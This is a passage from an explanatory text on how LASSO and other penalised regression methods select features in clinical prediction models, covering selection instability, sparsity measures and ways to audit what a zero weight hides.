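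Real correlated features are seldom identical, so small differences in the sample determine which one the LASSO keeps. For example, white-cell count and neutrophil count are likely to be correlated, because neutrophils are the most common kind of white cell. Suppose they correlate at 0.9, and that in a sample of 500 patients white-cell count correlates with length of stay at 0.31 and neutrophil count at 0.28. With a penalty strength of 0.10, the LASSO gives white-cell count a weight of 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21.

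Neutrophil count has a correlation of 0.28 with the outcome, but white-cell count already accounts for 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.189 of it. The remaining 0.091 is less than the penalty strength of 0.10, so neutrophil count gets a weight of zero. If the two sample correlations were swapped, neutrophil count would get a weight of 0.21 and white-cell count would get zero.

With 500 patients, the standard error of the gap between the two sample correlations is about 0.02, so the observed gap of 0.03 is only one and a half standard errors. Even if both counts were equally correlated with length of stay, roughly one sample in eight would show a gap at least this wide. A clinician who read the model might conclude that white cells matter and neutrophils don't, but another 500 patients from the same hospital could have produced a model that kept neutrophils instead.

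The two models would rank patients similarly overall, but they could disagree about individuals. For a patient whose white-cell count is two standard deviations above average and whose neutrophil count is one above, the first model predicts a stay 0.42 standard deviations longer than average, and the second predicts 0.21.

The penalty is only one cause of the problem. Without it, the weights in the example would be about 0.305 and 0.005, and they would also swap if the sample correlations did. But ordinary regression comes with standard errors, here about 0.10 for each weight, which would show the reader that the split is uncertain. A LASSO model is usually reported without them, and its exact zero looks more definite than 0.005. Ridge regression gives weights of 0.19 and 0.09, which at least show that both counts are related to the outcome.

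Fridgeirsson and colleagues say the LASSO tends to select one feature at random from a highly correlated group and set the rest to zero. Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing Linear Prediction Models using Autoencoder*, put each feature's chance of being selected from a highly correlated pair at about 50%. This description fits nearly identical features but overstates the problem for pairs like the two blood counts. The LASSO keeps both counts if their sample correlations with the outcome differ by less than about 0.02. If the counts were equally related to the outcome, it would keep both in about 70% of samples of 500 patients. That share would fall to about a quarter if the counts correlated with each other at 0.99.

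### The modeller's choice of penalty strength

In the blood-count example, the model gives weight to white-cell count but not to neutrophil count until the penalty strength falls to 0.01, when neutrophil count also gets some weight. Whether a feature's weight is zero therefore depends partly on the penalty strength, which has nothing to do with medicine.

Modellers usually choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They split the patients into, say, ten groups, fit the model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this with each group as the test group and for a range of strengths. They commonly choose the strength with the lowest average error. Alternatively, they choose the largest strength whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest, which gives a model with fewer features.

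The two rules can disagree widely. *Risk factors for prolonged respiratory support in late preterm infants* started with 44 candidate features. The first rule kept 29 and the second kept 7. The researchers considered 29 too many for a bedside tool, but the smaller set omitted features they thought clinically important, including the newborn's condition five minutes after birth and the acidity of the blood. They chose a penalty strength between the two, which kept ten features. This was a reasonable compromise, but it means the number of zero weights reflects the researchers' view of how long a bedside tool should be.

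Small samples make the choice of penalty strength unreliable. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, simulated 500 data sets at each of ten sample sizes, from 100 to 1,000 patients. Half the patients had the outcome, and only 5 of the 20 features were designed to predict it. The smaller the sample, the more the penalty strength chosen by cross-validation varied between data sets.

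Riley and colleagues then tested the models on 5,000 new patients and calculated the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, and if it is above 1, they are too close to the average. In the smallest samples, some methods gave slopes from about 0 to 5. The researchers conclude that penalties work well on average but are least reliable when modellers need them most. They recommend collecting enough data that the weights should need to shrink by no more than about 10%.

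### How often refitted models keep the same features

A modeller can use the bootstrap to check how much a selection depends on chance. In each round, the modeller draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. The modeller then repeats the whole fitting process on the new sample, including the choice of penalty strength. After several hundred rounds, the modeller calculates each feature's selection frequency, which is the share of refits that kept it.

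Published figures for how often a feature is kept across refits range from nearly always to just over half the time. *A nomogram for predicting the risk of persistent coronary artery aneurysms* reports 1,000 LASSO refits on data from children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels. The LASSO kept the maximum coronary Z-score, a measure of how wide a coronary artery is for the child's size, in every refit, and an age under 12 months in 97.9%. But it kept creatinine in only 53.4% and a liver enzyme in 53.1%, so a reader would have learned very little from seeing either one in a single fitted model.

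*Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* reports selection frequencies across refits ranging from 99.5% for heart rate to 34.0% for C reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Neutrophil percentage and body temperature, which also tend to rise with inflammation, appeared in 96.0% and 85.2% of refits and may have supplied much of the information that C reactive protein would have added. The researchers warn against using the frequencies to rank importance, because several features were correlated and every refit used the same penalty strength. Fixing the strength also makes a selection look more stable than it is, because it leaves out the uncertainty that Riley and colleagues measured.

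A high selection frequency doesn't guarantee a trustworthy weight either. *Exploratory Modeling of Postoperative Atrial Fibrillation After Cardiac Surgery with Cardiopulmonary Bypass* had 50 candidate features but only 16 patients with the outcome, an irregular heartbeat after surgery. An underactive thyroid was one of the features selected most often in 300 refits, but only nine patients had it. The researchers left it out of the final model. They also left out EuroSCORE II, an established surgical risk score, because its weight was positive in some refits and negative in others.

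Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measured how unstable feature selection affects individual predictions. They drew 752 patients from a database of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack. Of these patients, 53 had died within 30 days. The candidate features were seven real predictors, such as age and low blood pressure, and 20 columns of random numbers.

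Across the bootstrap refits, the LASSO sometimes kept random columns and sometimes dropped important predictors. For patients whose original predicted risk was 30%, the middle 95% of the refitted predictions ran from about 10% to 60%. A doctor might send home a patient with a 10% risk and admit one with a 60% risk, so the model's predictions for these patients were close to useless.

The LASSO still did better than no penalty. Without a penalty, the same range was about 5% to 70%, and the average difference between original and refitted predictions was 3.8 percentage points instead of 2.9. Removing the random columns from the candidates helped more, reducing the LASSO's average difference to 1.9 points. With all 40,830 patients and the seven real predictors, even an unpenalised model had an average difference of less than 0.3 points. Riley and Collins recommend refitting any new model at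 least 200 times and plotting how much each patient's prediction varies.

Hospital records contain many more correlated features than these examples. Gopakumar and colleagues used 3,338 features to predict whether patients with heart failure would return to hospital within six months. They refitted their models 500 times and compared each feature's average weight with its variation between refits. By this test, the LASSO gave only 3 of the top 50 features a weight clearly distinguishable from zero. The elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties so that correlated features tend to share weight, did so for 21.

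Selection varies even more when researchers also change the data source. Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'*, fitted 457 LASSO models for nine outcomes, including stroke and appendicitis. They used seven databases from the United States, Germany and Japan and tried several definitions of each outcome and of the patients at risk. Their stability measure equals 1 when all models for an outcome select the same features and about 0 when the overlap is no greater than chance. The highest value for any outcome was 0.18, or 0.44 when they counted only the features with the largest weights.

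The signs of the weights varied too. Among features that appeared in at least three models for the same outcome, only 27% to 54% always had the same sign, depending on the outcome. A feature's sign can change between models when they hold different other features constant. In the earlier example, the child's body weight would have had a positive sign if the formula had left out height.

These figures reflect both chance and differences in patients and record-keeping, such as those between an American insurer and a German clinic. Features with the largest weights overlapped much more within a database than between databases, at least for common outcomes such as stroke. Yet the models' AUCs fell only slightly on average in new databases. Good performance in another hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the features that matter there. To find those features, Markus and colleagues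 suggest examining each feature's association with the outcome separately. In the blood-count example, this would give correlations of 0.31 and 0.28, making it obvious that the two features are nearly interchangeable.

### Stability selection and split votes

Stability selection turns selection frequencies into a rule for choosing features. The modeller refits the LASSO on many random samples of the patients and keeps only the features that appear in more than a set share of the refits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who introduced the method in 2010, used samples half the size of the original. They proved that the average number of irrelevant features that pass is at most:

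q² / ((2t − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of candidate features, q is the average number that each refit keeps, and t is the required share. With 50 candidates, 10 features per refit and a required share of 90%, at most 2.5 irrelevant features will pass on average. The proof assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful in medical data, where only some irrelevant features are correlated with relevant ones.

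Okyere and Nyanney applied a version of the method to a well-known breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They fitted each model to 1,000 bootstrap samples at a fixed penalty strength and kept the features selected in at least 70% of them. The LASSO kept nine features, the elastic net 22 and ridge regression all 30, although all three models had an AUC of 0.999 in separate test patients. Ridge regression was bound to keep every feature because it never sets a weight to zero.

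The nine features that passed with the LASSO included the largest nuclear radius but not the largest perimeter or area. All three describe the size of the nucleus, so they are bound to be closely related, and all three passed with the elastic net. A pathologist who relied on the LASSO's list might wrongly think that perimeter and area are unrelated to cancer.

Stability selection can also reject every feature in a correlated group, because the refits differ in which ones they keep. In the earlier example of two features that correlate at 0.99 and are equally related to the outcome, the LASSO would keep both in about a quarter of samples and just one in the rest, so each would appear in a little over 60%. With a required share of 70%, stability selection would reject both, even though every refit used at least one of them. Counting how often a refit keeps at least one member of a correlated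 group would reveal this, provided the modeller has defined the groups in advance.

Bootstrapping can also make the opposite error and show the choice as more settled than it is, because bootstrap samples carry over chance patterns in the original data. In the blood-count example, refits would keep white-cell count about 99% of the time and neutrophil count about 30%, but this difference depends on the same gap of one and a half standard errors. If that gap had been reversed in the original sample, the two frequencies would have been swapped.

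Another approach is to consider stability when choosing the penalty strength. Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, did this with brain scans of 16 volunteers looking at pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They chose the strength that best combined accuracy with overlap between the features selected in different refits. This rule made the brain maps from different sparse methods more similar. They caution against maximising stability alone, since a model that always uses the same single feature is perfectly stable but may have no predictive value.

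Even a perfectly stable selection can hide indirect dependence. If urea predicts death slightly better than creatinine in a very large data set, every refit may keep urea and give creatinine a weight of zero, as in the invented model.

### Comparing penalties on large health databases

A comparison of seven methods by Fridgeirsson and colleagues can help someone choose a penalty. The researchers used five American databases of insurance claims and health records. The patients had depression and were starting drug treatment, and the models predicted 21 outcomes over the following year, such as stroke, fracture and insomnia. Apart from age, most features recorded whether a diagnosis, drug or procedure appeared in the patient's records during the previous year. The researchers fitted 840 models and tested each on the four databases it hadn't been fitted to.

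| Method | Typical number of features | Rank by AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 245 | Joint first |
| LASSO | 189 | Joint first |
| Ridge | 4,013 | Third |
| Broken adaptive ridge | 17 | Among the lowest |
| Iterative hard thresholding | 13 | Among the lowest |

The feature counts are medians, except for ridge regression, where the count is an average. The two remaining methods, adaptive LASSO and adaptive elastic net, penalise a feature less if a preliminary model gave it a large weight. They produced models with slightly fewer features than the ordinary versions and ranked between ridge and the L0 methods.

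The best and worst methods differed by 0.028 in AUC on average, both in the original database and in the others. Given 100 random pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, the best method would rank about three more pairs correctly than the worst. In slides presenting the study, Fridgeirsson (2024) reports that broken adaptive ridge had an AUC 0.025 lower than the LASSO's and used about 8% as many features. That loss in AUC is five times as large as in the dementia study described earlier, where age provided most of the predictive power.

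The L0 methods had the best calibration in the databases where the researchers fitted them, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between the best and worst methods. No method was clearly ahead in the other databases, so calibration is a poor reason to choose an L0 penalty for a model that will be used in other hospitals.

Very short models may also lose accuracy in small data sets. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports a comparison based on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the outcome. Ridge regression and the elastic net were among the best methods. The adaptive LASSO and SCAD, a penalty that stops increasing once a weight is large, were the least accurate of the penalised methods and among those that kept the fewest features.

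Fridgeirsson and colleagues recommend the LASSO when discrimination matters most and a computer will do the calculation. They recommend broken adaptive ridge when people need to understand the model or type in its inputs, which is sound advice for data entry. They expect clinicians to understand the shorter models better, but they didn't test this with clinicians or measure how often refits would select the same 17 features.

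## Counting near-zero weights

The best LASSO solution contains exact zeros, but some modellers fit linear models with software designed for neural networks, which tends to leave a weight like 0.004 where the solution has a zero. Counting the zeros in such a model requires a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero. The count depends on that cut-off, the units of the features and the number of candidate features.

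### Why some software leaves tiny weights

Neural-network software usually fits a model by gradient descent. At each step, it moves every weight in the direction that improves the objective, by the objective's slope for that weight times a small number called the learning rate. The slope of the LASSO penalty is the same however small the weight is. With a penalty strength of 0.10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty moves every weight by 0.01 at each step. If an irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.004, the next step moves it past zero to −0.006, and the following step moves it back to 0.004.

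*GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) shows that gradient methods fail to give sparse LASSO solutions even for a simple linear model, and that a stronger penalty can increase the total size of the weights. In the example, doubling the penalty strength lengthens each step to 0.02, so the weight bounces between values that average 0.01 in size instead of 0.005. A lower learning rate shrinks these values but doesn't make them zero.

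Specialised LASSO software avoids the problem with an extra rule. Raff and Holt (2026) explain in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* that a weight that is already zero moves only if the slope of the fit is steeper than the slope of the penalty. Without this rule, software usually treats the penalty's slope at zero as zero, so the slightest chance association with the outcome pushes the weight away from zero again.

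The alternative is to round small weights to zero after training. *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* (2008) does this in its experiments with a simple gradient method, and *Stochastic Training of Neural Networks via Successive Convex Approximations* (2017) calls it a necessary extra step for neural networks trained with a LASSO penalty. Wang and colleagues also trained their linear models with a gradient method, so they had good reason to count near-zero weights instead of exact zeros.

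### Turning the 1% rule into a count

Wang and colleagues set the cut-off at 1% of the largest absolute weight. In the invented model that is 0.006, which leaves four of the six weights to read.

Wang and colleagues applied the rule to two hospital tasks. One used 4,739 yes-or-no features to predict infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. The other used 130 features to predict whether patients in intensive care would die in hospital. They report only the share of weights below the cut-off, but multiplying the remaining share by the number of features gives the approximate number above it.

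| Penalty | Infection: near-zero share | Infection: weights left | Death: near-zero share | Death: weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' own | 98.0% | 95 | 79.4% | 27 |
| Elastic net | 88.0% | 570 | 64.9% | 46 |
| LASSO | 85.6% | 680 | 77.9% | 29 |
| Weighted ridge | 75.5% | 1,160 | 6.9% | 121 |

The paper's own penalty favours features that experts already recognise. On the infection task, it leaves 98.0% of weights near zero, compared with 85.6% for the LASSO. The LASSO therefore has seven times as many weights left to review, a difference that is easy to miss in the percentages. At two minutes per weight, an auditor would need about three hours for the first model and 23 for the second.

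The percentages are even less useful for comparing models with different numbers of features. In the model for death, 79.4% of the weights are near zero, compared with 98.0% in the model for infection, but the death model has fewer weights left to read (27 instead of 95).

The cut-off can also make a model look sparse when the penalty doesn't set any weights to zero. One example is weighted ridge regression, which puts a heavier penalty on features that experts haven't singled out. Three quarters of its weights in the infection model were below the cut-off.

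Another model for infection used only 264 features that experts had identified as risk factors, and its listed sparsity is 99.8%. The largest weight is always above the cut-off, so the sparsity across 264 features could be at most 99.6%. Wang and colleagues must have counted as zeros the 4,475 features that the model never received. Those features alone make the sparsity at least 94%, whatever the fitted weights are.

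### Near-zero weights that still matter

A weight's size depends on the unit of its feature, so a change of units can push it below a fixed cut-off. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.3 per mg/dL of creatinine. One mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, so the model would need a weight of 0.0034 per µmol/L to make the same predictions. With a cut-off of 0.005, that weight would count as zero. Yet in either unit, a rise from 1 to 3 mg/dL (88 to 265 µmol/L) adds 0.6 to the score and multiplies the odds by 1.8.

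A cut-off relative to the largest weight has the same problem when features have different units. Blood pH varies so little between patients that its weight could be −5 per unit. The 1% cut-off would then be 0.05, so a weight of 0.04 per year of age would count as near zero, although a 40-year age difference adds 1.6 to the score. Standardising the features first solves the problem in both examples.

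One very large weight can also make all the others count as zero. A model might have 300 yes-or-no features, each with a weight of 0.05, so none is near zero. The modeller then adds a rare diagnosis that only three patients had, all of whom died. If the penalty is weak, the fit keeps improving as the weight on this diagnosis grows, so that weight might reach 6. The cut-off would then rise to 0.06 and the sparsity would jump from 0% to 99.7%, even if the other weights hadn't changed.

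Something similar may have happened in the model with 264 risk factors. Its listed sparsity implies that only about nine weights were above the cut-off, although the model used a ridge penalty. One or two very large weights would explain this.

Standardising helps here too. If 1 patient in 1,000 has the diagnosis, its standard deviation is about 0.032, so a weight of 6 becomes about 0.19. But standardising can also hide a rare feature. A diagnosis that affects 1 patient in 10,000 and has a weight of 0.5 has a standardised weight of 0.005, which is below the invented model's cut-off. Having that diagnosis still multiplies a patient's odds by 1.65. An auditor should therefore check the raw weights of rare yes-or-no features as well as the standardised ones.

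Small weights can also add up. If a model's largest weight is 1.0, the cut-off is 0.01, so a weight of 0.009 counts as near zero. A patient who has 200 yes-or-no features with that weight gets 1.8 added to the score, which multiplies the odds by six and would raise a risk of 7.6% to 33%. Few patients have so many features. In a study of hospital readmissions described below, the average was about 36, which would add 0.32 to the score and multiply the odds by 1.4.

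Correlation makes the combined effect larger. Suppose the 200 features are standardised measurements instead. If they are uncorrelated, high values of some mostly cancel out low values of others, and their total contribution has a standard deviation of 0.13. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.28. The feature with the largest weight contributes a standard deviation of only 1.0, so the 200 features with near-zero weights would together separate patients more than it does. This is most likely with ridge regression and other penalties that spread weight across correlated features.

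### What counts as one feature

The number of weights also depends on how the modeller prepared the data. For the infection task, Wang and colleagues divided each continuous measurement into ranges, such as quintiles, and gave each range its own yes-or-no feature, with another for whether the measurement was missing. A single measurement such as heart rate could therefore become six features, so a doctor can't tell from a count of 95 weights how many measurements the model uses.

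The death-prediction task used 37 measurements that change over time and four general facts, such as age. Each measurement was summarized by its highest, average and lowest value over 48 hours, and 15 of them also had their most abnormal value in the first 24 hours included. The 27 weights above the cut-off could therefore come from as few as seven measurements or as many as 27 measurements and facts.

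Dividing a measurement into ranges also makes the number of zeros partly arbitrary. Suppose patients in the top fifth for heart rate have log-odds 0.4 higher than everyone else. The modeller can give the top fifth a weight of 0.4 and the other four ranges zero, or give the top fifth zero and the others −0.4, and raise the intercept by 0.4. The predictions are identical, but the first version has four zeros and the second has one.

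Adding features that record missing values can greatly increase the number of candidates. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, point out that one missingness indicator per feature turns d features into 2d. If the weight of each feature can also change when another is missing, the total becomes d(d − 1) + 2d, which is 2,450 for the 49 features in one of their intensive care data sets. The same model, using ten of the original features, has a sparsity of 80% out of 49 candidates and 99.6% out of 2,450.

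A missing-value indicator can also be informative in itself. McTavish and colleagues note that people who are unlikely to have a disease are unlikely to get tested for it. A model might therefore give zero weight to every level of lactate but a negative weight to a missing lactate result. A reader who saw only the zeros would miss that the model uses the doctor's decision not to order the test.

McTavish and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of non-zero weights. Their models are generalised additive models, which replace each feature's single weight with a curve. Here the curve is a staircase, and each step has its own weight. They report that fewer than 40 weights were enough to match the accuracy of models that filled in missing values. This count is strict, because a feature with four steps counts four times. But a logistic regression with 40 weights could use 40 different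 features, so the two counts aren't comparable.

### Other measures of sparsity

The simplest alternative is to count the weights that are exactly zero. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider this unsuitable for most practical purposes because it treats a tiny weight the same as a large one. They also see a problem with counting weights below a fixed cut-off, because the result depends heavily on the cut-off chosen.

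Hurley and Rickard compared 15 measures against six requirements, four of which economists had proposed for measures of inequality in wealth. Moving some weight from a large feature to a smaller one should lower the sparsity, for example, and multiplying every weight by the same number should leave it unchanged. Only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality in income, met all six. To calculate it, sort the N absolute weights from smallest to largest and call the k-th one c(k):

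Gini = 1 − 2 × sum over k of [c(k) / total absolute weight] × [(N − k + ½) / N]

The Gini index is 0 when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one of many features has all the weight. In the invented model, the sorted weights are 0, 0.004, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, which add up to 1.954. Multiplying them by 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and adding the results gives 3.593. Dividing by 6 × 1.954 gives 0.306, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.306, or about 0.39.

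The next table compares the measures on the invented model and on two of the examples above.

| Model | Non-zero weights | Share below 0.005 | Share below 1% of the largest | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented six-feature model | 5 of 6 | 33% | 33% | 0.39 |
| One weight of 1.0 and 200 of 0.009 | 201 of 201 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.35 |
| One weight of 6 and 300 of 0.05 | 301 of 301 | 0% | 99.7% | 0.28 |

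The 1% rule makes the two large models look extremely sparse. The Gini index ranks them as less sparse than the six-feature model, because their small weights make up a large part of the total. The fixed cut-off of 0.005 counts none of their weights as zero, but raising it to 0.01 would count 99.5% of the middle model's weights as zero.

The Gini index has drawbacks for a clinician or an auditor. It doesn't measure how many weights they have to read, so repeating every weight in a list a hundred times leaves it unchanged. Like the 1% rule, it depends on the units and rises when the modeller adds useless candidate features. Adding six features with zero weight to the invented model would raise its index from 0.39 to 0.69 without changing any prediction.

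For each penalty, Wang and colleagues tried many settings and discarded the models that were significantly less accurate than the best. They chose the sparsest remaining model by the Gini index, but reported its share of near-zero weights. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, so the published shares may not be the highest that each penalty could reach at that accuracy. A reader who cares about the number of weights would have to repeat the selection using that number.

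Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, worry that sparse models can hide bias, and propose a measure called feature density, which is based on predictions instead of weights. To compute it, they start with only the model's intercept and measure the error on test patients. They then restore one feature at a time, always the one that most reduces the error on a separate set of patients, and measure the test error again after each. The feature density is the average height of the resulting error curve, after rescaling it to start at 100 and end at 0.

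If the error of a four-feature model falls from 100 to 40, 15, 5 and 0, the density is 27.5. If the error falls in equal steps of 25, the density is 50. A model that relies on a few of many features has a density close to 0. Changing a feature's unit doesn't affect the density, because the feature's weight changes to compensate and the predictions stay the same.

Across ten data sets with 6 to 57 features, the average density was 17.9 for the LASSO and 19.4 for logistic regression. Chang and colleagues fitted the logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which has no built-in tendency to produce zeros, but most of its predictive power still came from a few features. Two data sets accounted for more than two thirds of the gap between the averages. In one of them, on breast cancer, the density was 6.6 for the LASSO and 13.0 for logistic regression. On the intensive care and criminal justice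 data, the two methods had the same density to one decimal place.

Feature density is therefore a good way to find out whether a model needs most of its features to predict well. It doesn't replace counting weights, since the logistic regression would still take longer to read if it had more weights. Calculating it also requires data from test patients, so an auditor who has only the formula can't do it.

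### Zeros that follow the disease codes

The readmission study shows why the position of the zeros also matters. *Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Jiang, Hewner and Chandola, 2018) used insurance records of 11,774 New York patients on Medicaid, a public programme for people with low incomes, to predict which patients had had two hospital stays within 30 days of each other. The features were 11,881 diagnosis codes, plus age, sex and type of insurance plan. The codes form a hierarchy in which 19 broad categories, such as mental disorders, divide into progressively narrower groups of diseases.

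The LASSO ignores this hierarchy. Jiang and colleagues compared it with two penalties that also discourage the model from using many groups of codes. The sparse group penalty uses only the broad categories, and the tree penalty uses groups at every level.

| Penalty | Zero weights | Non-zero weights (approximate) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 45% | 6,500 | 0.689 |
| LASSO | 92% | 950 | 0.715 |
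| Tree | 94% | 700 | 0.719 |
| Sparse group | 97% | 350 | 0.724 |

The sparse group model has the largest share of zeros, so it is the easiest to read by that measure. The tree model has twice as many non-zero weights, but they fall into fewer groups of diseases. At the narrowest level of grouping, the tree model has at least one non-zero weight in 172 of the 1,193 groups, compared with 196 for the sparse group model. At the broadest level, it has them in 14 of the 20 groups, one of which is for features that aren't diagnoses, compared with 16 for the sparse group model.

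Jiang and colleagues regard the tree model as better aligned with the hierarchy and used it to interpret their results. A doctor who reads by topic could skip more whole branches of disease in that model, while one who checks every line would prefer the sparse group model, which has half as many weights. The difference in skipped branches is modest, and the researchers didn't test either model with readers, so the study doesn't settle which is easier to understand.

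The 45% for ridge regression looks odd, since ridge doesn't normally produce zeros. It probably arose because many codes never appeared in the training patients' records. Ridge would give such a code a weight of exactly zero, because a non-zero weight would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If that is the reason, nearly half of the features would have had zero weights under any of the four penalties. These zeros would reflect a lack of data, so they aren't evidence about whether the diagnoses matter.

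The reported figures for the size of the tree model are also inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues write that it has 437 non-zero weights, but their count of 11,181 zeros among 11,884 features leaves 703. They discuss about 40 features with the largest weights, including codes for suicidal thoughts, infections after surgery and lack of housing. That is fewer than one in ten of the non-zero weights by either count. The remaining non-zero weights may add up to a substantial part of a patient's score, as in the example with 200 small weights.

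### Reporting a count that others can check

Raff and Holt found poor reporting in papers that compare LASSO software. Many tested only penalties so strong that about 100 features out of millions survived, and didn't state the penalty strength on a comparable scale or the number of features left. Raff and Holt also criticise the field's "reliance on sparsity as a proxy for reasonableness" and its lack of attention to accuracy. Reports on clinical models need the same details, because a model with 98% of its weights near zero could have two weights left or two thousand.

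A useful report should first state whether the weights are per raw unit or per standard deviation, and how the modeller scaled yes-or-no features. It should then give the cut-off as both a rule and a number, and list exact zeros separately from small weights. It should also define the denominator, including whether it covers missing-value indicators, separate ranges of one measurement, and codes that no patient had. Finally, it should give the number of weights above the cut-off and the number of clinical measurements they represent.

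The accuracy figures should come from a model without the small weights. The modeller sets those weights to exactly zero, re-estimates the intercept and tests the shortened model on new patients. Wang and colleagues don't describe doing this, so their AUCs presumably come from models that still contained the small weights.

The test should cover calibration too, because a shift in everyone's risk can leave the AUC unchanged. If every patient has 36 features, each with a weight of 0.009, removing those weights without adjusting the intercept lowers every patient's odds by more than a quarter. The modeller should also report the largest change in any individual's risk, since an average can hide a large error for a patient with many small contributions.

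In the invented model, the six candidate features are standardised, and the cut-off is 1% of the largest weight, or 0.006. Creatinine's weight is exactly zero and sodium's is 0.004, which leaves four features above the cut-off, each a blood or bedside measurement or a fact about the patient. Setting sodium's weight to zero changes the predicted risk by at most 0.3 percentage points for anyone whose sodium is within three standard deviations of the average.

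## Testing what a zero weight hides

In the invented model, creatinine has a weight of zero, but the score still tracks it through urea. An auditor with patient records can test for this indirect dependence in several ways, and each can miss something that another would detect.

### Multiplying the weights by the covariances

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own means. For standardised features it equals the correlation. To find out how the score varies with feature j, the auditor multiplies every weight in the model by the covariance between that weight's feature and feature j, and adds up the results:

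a(j) = sum over k of covariance(j, k) × w(k)

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the resulting list of values an activation pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a paper for brain researchers, whose sensors often pick up overlapping signals. They warn that a sensor can have a small weight even though it carries the signal, or a large weight even though it doesn't, so a surgeon who used a model's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

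For creatinine, only urea's term is non-zero, so the sum gives the 0.36 calculated earlier, close in size to blood pressure's −0.40.

The calculation is more useful when an omitted variable correlates weakly with many features. A variable that correlates at 0.3 with each of ten features weighted 0.15 gets a value of 0.45, the same as urea, even though no single correlation is close to the 0.8 at which researchers often start to worry about overlap.

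The value for each variable is its covariance with the score. An auditor can therefore calculate it for anything in the patients' records, including variables that the modeller never considered, such as ethnicity. If the hospital didn't record the variable, the auditor can't run the test.

The pattern describes the score, not the outcome. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* makes this distinction for a model that predicts age from brain scans, where the pattern relates each feature to predicted age instead of actual age. The two relationships can differ noticeably in a LASSO model. In the earlier blood-count example, white-cell count had a weight of 0.21 and neutrophil count had a weight of zero. Their covariances with the predicted length of stay were 0.21 and 0.19, so the prediction tracks both counts almost equally.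 The pattern understates their correlations with the actual length of stay, which were 0.31 and 0.28, because the LASSO shrank the white-cell weight. Haufe and colleagues note that the two sets of covariances are equal in ordinary least-squares regression, which has no penalty.

They also suggest applying a LASSO penalty to the pattern itself if the modeller believes that the signal appears in only a few features. In the invented model, a small penalty would remove sodium and keep creatinine. This would give a short list of the variables that the score tracks, rather than the variables in the formula.

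With only 500 patients, each value would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the score tracks creatinine or blood pressure more closely. Covariance also misses some curved relationships. If the score were equally high for patients with very low and very high potassium, its covariance with potassium could be zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the method to more complex models by fitting a simple linear model around one case and calculating covariances among similar cases. This requires enough similar cases in the training data, and there may be too few for patients with rare conditions.

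### Predicting the omitted variable

In another test, the auditor fits a model to predict the omitted variable from the retained features and measures its accuracy on new patients. In the invented model, urea explains 64% of the variance in creatinine (the square of their 0.8 correlation), and the other features add nothing. The auditor then repeats the test with the score as the only input. The score explains 13% of the variance in creatinine, because it also reflects age, lactate and blood pressure.

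The first figure measures how much the patient's form reveals about creatinine, and the second measures how much the score alone reveals. The second figure matters more to an auditor who is worried about predictions, but it can miss effects that cancel out.

For example, an omitted variable might correlate at 0.6 with each of two features that are uncorrelated with each other and have weights of 0.4 and −0.4. Its covariance with the score is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so neither the activation pattern nor a linear prediction from the score would show a relationship. Yet the two features together explain 72% of the variable's variance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers such cancellation unfair when the variable is a protected attribute such as race, since a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another. Ferrara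 tests for this by trying to predict a person's group from each feature's contribution to the prediction.

In a linear model, each contribution is the weight times the feature's value. A linear test based on contributions is therefore equivalent to one based on the retained features, and it can raise false alarms. If sodium identified a patient's ethnic group, the test would succeed even though sodium's weight of 0.004 has almost no effect on anyone's risk.

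In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a model stops using a variable directly. They used the Adult data set, a collection of American census records, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then retrained their model so that changing only a person's sex no longer changed the prediction. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of the test cases. The gap between men and women in the rate of high-income predictions fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points.

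The retrained model relied more on marital status and on a field called "relationship", whose categories include husband and wife. It no longer depended directly on sex, but most of its indirect dependence remained. People can also deliberately make a feature's reported importance low, so an auditor should compare the predictions themselves between groups.

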